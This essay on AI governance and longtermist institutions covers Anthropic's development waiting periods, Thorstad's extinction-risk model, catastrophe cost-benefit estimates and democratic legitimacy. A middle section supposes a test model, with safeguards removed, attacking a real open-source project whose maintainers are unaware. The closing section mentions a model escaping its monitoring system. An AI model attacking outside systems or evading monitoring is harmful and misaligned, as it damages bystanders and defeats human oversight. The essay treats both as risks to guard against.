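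*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah runs the pilot under what it calls a Learning Laboratory, and that the state added two others at the same time, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. The three pilots cover different tasks, so comparing them won't show how much supervision an AI prescriber needs. Utah could presumably learn that by randomly assigning acne patients to two schedules of physician review. But people tend to dislike this kind of comparison, even when they would accept either schedule for everyone.

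### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic is trying a strict rule as an experiment. It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, so that each model doesn't immediately speed up work on the next, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei, its chief executive, wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days, so the company is testing a much shorter wait than he proposes, though it may lengthen it over time. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will extend the delay if its safety and security haven't improved enough by then.

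Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, and says the true figure is probably slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

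The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it in place as AI research became increasingly automated. Lifland estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these figures depend on the AI Futures Project's modelling and are very uncertain.

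Anthropic's measures provide little extra time, but they may still be useful experiments. Lifland likes the 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones. Anthropic can end either measure whenever it wants, and the immediate burden falls mainly on its shareholders and customers. If a less careful company gained ground in the meantime, other people would be worse off too, but that is a small worry when the delay is only a few days.

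Anthropic has already benefited from the training delay. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and The Straits Times reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders have learned less from it. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have paused anyway. METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic has allowed to assess its safety practices, might be able to answer that. For other companies and governments to learn from the 14-day wait, Anthropic would have to publish which problems it found during each wait and whether it would have caught them anyway. Even then, they would learn little about a 90-day wait, which would put more pressure on a company to cheat.

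### A safety test that reaches a bystander

Tests meant to make AI safer can carry risks too. Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a model would attack other people's software. Testers remove the model's safeguards but leave it connected to the internet, and it attacks a real project whose maintainers don't know about the test. The test is an experiment with a technology, but the rules for running such tests are an institution, and in this case they would have failed to protect bystanders.

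MacKay argues that anyone weighing the risks of a policy experiment should count the risks to bystanders as well as participants. MacKay also thinks private experimenters must take more care than governments to get consent, because legitimate governments have a right to rule over their residents. That right would do little to reduce the care the institute must take, because a software project's maintainers may live anywhere in the world, and one country's agency has no right to rule over most of them.

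A project can reject or delete a harmful contribution, but if users have already copied it, removing every copy may be impossible. Testing in an isolated imitation of the internet would protect bystanders, though it would be less realistic. This suggests that testers should use one by default whenever they have removed a model's safeguards.

The institute would learn something about the model and its own precautions, but other testers would learn from the accident only if the institute published what happened. Its staff might prefer to keep quiet, for the same reason that Campbell's administrators fear evaluation. This suggests that the institute should commit, before the test begins, to publishing the results.

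## Long-term institutions and the claims of people alive now

When a safety test damages somebody's software project, the maintainers are harmed for knowledge that mostly benefits other people. Longtermists may ask everyone alive today to accept something similar. If governments slow AI down or spend heavily on making it safe for the sake of the distant future, people alive now bear the burden, and most of the people who might benefit don't exist yet.

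Schmidt and Barrett think the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals, partly because institutions have large, broad and lasting effects. The United States federal government budgeted about $6 trillion of spending for 2022, and its laws have effects beyond its spending. A competent and honest government copes better with most crises, whether pandemics or wars. The American constitution still constrains what Americans can do, and many former colonies still struggle with institutions that colonisers left behind. New technology could make such effects larger and more permanent, as in the chapter's examples of AI and lock-in.

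Schmidt and Barrett also cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe how institutions can reinforce themselves. A small group that extracts most of a country's wealth can buy political influence and use it to extract more. With AI, a few companies with enormous profits could similarly gain influence over the rules meant to restrain them. But a lasting effect helps a planner only if somebody can predict whether it will be good, and Barrett's own work on complexity gives reason to doubt that anyone can.

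The chapter also argues that some standard objections to longtermism, such as its reliance on tiny probabilities, are weaker when longtermism is applied to institutions. Suppose a donor can save a hundred lives for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves a thousand lives on average, so a donor who maximises expected value must take it, which many people find fanatical. A government that sets up a safety agency rarely faces such long odds. People can also demand more of a government, which has no family or hobbies to give up, and they expect more impartiality from legislators than from parents.

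These replies are only partly convincing. Governments get their money from taxpayers, and Schmidt and Barrett concede in a footnote that longtermist institutions might demand more of individuals than other institutions do. Someone who campaigns for an AI agency also has only a small chance of success. Schmidt and Barrett's argument is about which institutions are good, and they say it doesn't imply that individual longtermists should work on institutions.

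### Urgent and patient reform

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, MacAskill and the philosopher Tyler John propose some reforms that could be urgent, in Schmidt and Barrett's sense, and one that is clearly patient. They blame short-sighted government on politicians who know too little about the future, care too little about it, or work under rules, such as frequent elections, that punish them for looking ahead.

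One of their proposals is an independent research institute inside government, which would choose its own topics and might be able to require legislators to read and answer its reports. The United States had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. It produced 750 studies, and one analysis credits its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. A new office could report on AI within a year or two, so it could serve an urgent purpose.

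John and MacAskill also want a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years and advise the government on behalf of future generations. A third proposal would require legislators to publish a "posterity impact statement" for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. Barrett's work on complexity is a reason not to rely much on these statements. Thirty-year forecasts for an AI law would be mostly guesswork, but a statement could still be useful if it specified what results would show the law was failing and when to check for them.

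John and MacAskill's most ambitious idea is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations, which they describe in *The Long View*, edited by Cargill and John (2021). Its members would be ordinary citizens and experts chosen by lot, and their pensions would depend on how well things had turned out some decades later. John and MacAskill expect that this reform might take decades or centuries. They recommend starting with modest bodies because stronger ones haven't lasted. Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill think bodies with vetoes or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government.

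Barrett warns reformers about this backlash, and it creates an awkward choice for AI governance. An advisory office may survive because it can't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. Pensions tied to results decades away would also give feedback far too late to correct a mistake about AI.

### What a safer century is worth

Urgent reform may seem the obvious choice if humanity could destroy itself this century. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of Barrett's co-editors, uses a simple model in *High risk, low reward* to show why it isn't so obvious. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so this one contributes *v*(1 − *r*) on average, the next contributes *v*(1 − *r*)², and so on forever. The sum is

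expected value = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. Suppose an AI agency removes all of this century's risk but doesn't change the risk in later ones. People are then certain to get this century and can expect another four after it, so the total rises from four to five. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries, but removing this century's risk still adds only one.

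One century is a lot. An agency that reduced the risk from 20% to 19% would add a twentieth of that, or five more years of human existence. Thorstad's model therefore leaves a good case for the agency, but it undermines the claim that reducing the risk is astronomically more valuable than, for example, reducing poverty.

Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If each century is better than the last, reducing risk is worth more, but usually not vastly more while the risk stays at 20%. An institution that lowered the risk in every future century would also be worth more, which favours patient reform. Even so, a permanent 10% cut, from 20% to 18%, would be worth only five-ninths of a century. A permanent 90% cut would be worth 45 centuries, but it is hard to believe that any institution could work so well forever.

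The result changes a lot if humanity is in a "time of perils", a few dangerous centuries followed by a very long period of safety. Suppose the risk is 20% per century now and will later fall to 0.1%. If the danger lasts one century, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries of expected value. If it lasts five centuries, the gain is about 83 centuries, and if it lasts twenty, about four. Thorstad thinks the evidence for a time of perils is weak, and Schmidt and Barrett call the hypothesis controversial.

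AI might provide a reason to believe that existential risk will fall and stay low. Perhaps the dangerous period is the one in which people build powerful AI, and a safe system could then protect them from all other risks. But a world that kept its risk at 0.1% for a thousand centuries would have to be extraordinarily stable, and that stability might also prevent people from correcting its injustices. One can infer from Barrett's work that anyone who hopes for such safety has to explain how institutions could still improve.

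### When the stakes are high

Suppose the stakes really are enormous. Schmidt and Barrett adapt an argument from Greaves and MacAskill that they would then override most other moral concerns:

- **Premise A:** When a choice makes a very large difference to how much good there is, that difference largely outweighs other considerations, such as rights and fairness.
- **Premise B:** When a choice of institutions significantly affects the long-term future, in expectation, it makes a very large difference of this kind.
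- **Conclusion:** People should choose such institutions largely by how much good they can expect from them.

Premise A is plausible in emergencies. A government may seize private boats to rescue people from a flood, though on an ordinary day this would be theft. The example is persuasive partly because a flood is temporary. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting a very similar principle. Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, points out that if high stakes can override a ban on harming people, and tens of trillions of future lives are always at stake, the ban never applies. Longtermists must then either accept that society might systematically neglect present people or find a principle that sometimes gives present people priority. Hupfer considers and rejects several such principles.

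Some critics of premise B deny that large numbers of people produce large stakes. They may think that a serious harm to one person matters more than any number of smaller harms to others. Or they may think that creating happy people is neither good nor bad, so extinction is terrible for the people it kills but the absence of later generations is no further loss. Others doubt that institutions can predictably affect the distant future.

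In *Social Beneficence*, Barrett rejects the neutral view, on which creating a person makes the world neither better nor worse. One objection can be illustrated by a couple who could have no child, a contented child, or the same child with a much happier life. On the neutral view, having no child is exactly as good as either alternative, so the two alternatives must be equally good, although the happier life is clearly better for the child. Barrett admits that the debate is complicated and doesn't claim to settle it.

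*Social Beneficence* is mainly about the philosopher John Rawls's claim that justice is the first virtue of institutions. Barrett thinks political philosophers have assumed this without good reason. Some say justice comes first because its duties are strict, while people can choose when and how to be charitable. But a strict duty can still be weak. Suppose you have promised to meet someone, and on the way a billionaire offers to give a million dollars to effective charities if you stop to chat. Barrett thinks you should stop, even though this breaks your promise and no particular person has a right to the money. Rights don't guarantee priority either, since even the libertarian Robert Nozick allowed that people might override them to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror".

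Barrett's clearest example of a great loss that isn't an injustice is the absence of future people after extinction, since people who never exist can't complain of unfair treatment. Extinction would also harm the last generation, but Barrett thinks justice to that generation plausibly requires only a tolerable level of risk. Justice might not require a fail-safe that helped a few survivors rebuild after a disaster had killed nearly everyone. An AI dictatorship would be different because it could wrong every generation that lived under it.

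Barrett concludes that people have to weigh justice against beneficence in each case. This conclusion is weaker than premise A, since someone could agree with all of *Social Beneficence* and still think that justice often outweighs beneficence when the stakes are high.

### Justifying the cost to those who pay

The philosopher Valerie Soon thinks that people who lose out for the sake of the future are owed a justification, because people are uncertain about morality and reasonably disagree about how much is at stake (abstract of *What We Owe the Future Is not Ours Alone To Give*, 2026, on PhilPeople).

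Barrett discusses a similar requirement, that governments justify their institutions to all reasonable people, and doubts that it should outweigh everything else when millions or trillions of lives are at stake. Barrett says that if someone sincerely denies any duty to save a drowning child, others may still force that person to help. This comparison would work better for an asteroid that astronomers had already spotted than for AI, because everyone can see that the child is drowning, but people disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and whether a given law would prevent it.

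Suppose a government slows AI research, and a patient gets a new drug later as a result. An official who justified the slowdown by appealing to trillions of future people would be asking the patient to accept longtermism. A better justification would show that the slowdown reduced the patient's own chance of dying, even counting the delay to the drug.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, offer this second kind of justification for government spending. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a 17% risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. If the risk is constant, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

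They then propose measures such as better vaccines, systems for detecting new pathogens, and research on AI safety, which together would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for a decade leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

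The 0.1-point figure is doubtful because it comes from judgement rather than data, but the measures would still pay for themselves at about 0.06 points. The AI part is particularly cheap, at up to $10 billion, and on the same assumptions it would be worth the money if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

This argument supports research and better government oversight more than it supports a long pause. On the same figures, reducing the risk by a full percentage point would be worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans. A pause that achieved this would fail the test if it cost them more than that in lost growth and delayed medicine. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject a policy that imposed extreme costs on them for tiny reductions in risk. They suggest that longtermists persuade the public to pay for extra measures that mainly help the distant future, such as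 refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

Private donors already pay for some safety work, and critics consider it undemocratic for billionaires to choose the priorities. "Philanthropy for the Disenfranchised", a forthcoming article by Barrett, is on this subject. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that the worry about democracy may apply more to donors who bypass the democratic process than to longtermist institutions.

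### Emergency powers over AI

A policy can be good without anyone having the right to impose it. Barrett leaves legitimacy, a government's right to rule, outside the main argument of *Social Beneficence*, but Schmidt and Barrett take it up. Common theories of legitimacy variously require that people consent to a government's rule, that it act through a fair democratic procedure, or that it be able to justify its laws to all reasonable citizens. Many longtermist policies might fail these tests because most citizens don't share longtermist priorities. However, Schmidt and Barrett cite a survey in which most lawyers and laypeople thought the law should protect future people much more than it does.

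In the most extreme case, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if people could make weapons as deadly as nuclear bombs in their garages, and whether preventing this might require a global surveillance state. As long as building a dangerous AI system takes a huge data centre, governments can inspect a few large buildings and leave everyone else alone. As better software reduces the computing power needed, they would have to watch more people to get the same protection. This is a reason to develop defences that don't rely on surveillance while inspection is still easy.

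The philosopher Ross Mittiga argues that a sufficiently grave danger can make emergency powers legitimate, as many people thought during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that climate change may be a continuing emergency. Longtermists could make the same argument about AI. Schmidt and Barrett reply that although a government can lose its right to rule by acting very badly, few theorists think it can gain that right by doing enough good. Schmidt and Barrett also think a permanent emergency should alarm longtermists, because it might lock in bad values or let a dictator take over for the long term. The danger would be greater with AI, since a government could use the systems that find illegal AI projects to find its opponents too.

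The political theorist Ludvig Beckman says present governments don't rule future people, who can repeal the laws they inherit, so there is less reason to worry about their consent. This is reasonable for ordinary legislation, but it fails for a lock-in. If a government gave an all-powerful AI goals that nobody could change, it would be ruling people who had no chance to vote on those goals or repeal them. So someone who thinks future people need no say in today's tax rates could still think those people have a claim against a permanent AI regime.

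International control of AI could increase the same danger. In *Social Beneficence*, Barrett suggests that extinction risk may justify more global governance, because every country benefits from safety and each can leave the cost to others. In the later chapter, Barrett and Schmidt set this argument against Caplan's fear of permanent tyranny. However, governments can share costs without creating a global authority. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that would cost $1 trillion and reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

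Verifying limits on AI is harder, since inspectors need access to data centres and some way to respond to cheating. Barrett's preference for institutions that people can correct suggests that countries should start with joint inspections and divide enforcement among several parties. Dividing enforcement would make tyranny less likely, but it might also make it easier for a country that wanted to cheat to block a response.

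### Experts, voters and the long term

Schmidt and Barrett think the evidence favours democracy over leaving AI to experts or to a government that doesn't face elections, even if the danger is grave and technical. Democracies tend to have better records on human rights and health, rarely fight one another, and arguably grow faster. Authoritarian governments have done poorly on the environment, despite facing less pressure from voters. The only systematic attempt Schmidt and Barrett know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation with democracy.

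This evidence is suggestive at best. Democracies tend to be richer, which might explain some of their success, and none of these measures shows how well a government would handle advanced AI. Elections also give politicians reason to neglect dangers that may not appear until they have left office.

Schmidt and Barrett add a theoretical argument about groups. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member if each member has a better than even chance of being right and they judge independently. In a group of 101 people, the majority is right about 84% of the time if each person has a 55% chance of being right, but only about 16% of the time if each has a 45% chance. According to a related theorem, the subject of a 2025 paper by Barrett, a diverse group solves problems better under certain conditions than a group of the most capable individuals,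 because its members get stuck in different places.

These results could justify rule by experts if ordinary people were usually wrong about the long term and experts were usually right. But Schmidt and Barrett suggest that experts may not be much better than anyone else, in which case excluding other people would lose the benefits of diversity and add very little competence.

The argument doesn't apply when everyone is guessing at random, since voting won't make their answers more accurate. It works best for questions on which many people know a little and nobody knows much, such as how an AI law will change working life over twenty years. It is less useful for deciding whether a model can escape its monitoring system, where a few engineers may know far more than everyone else. The members' judgements also have to be fairly independent of one another. A futures assembly would lose much of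 its advantage if everything its members knew about AI came from one company's briefing.
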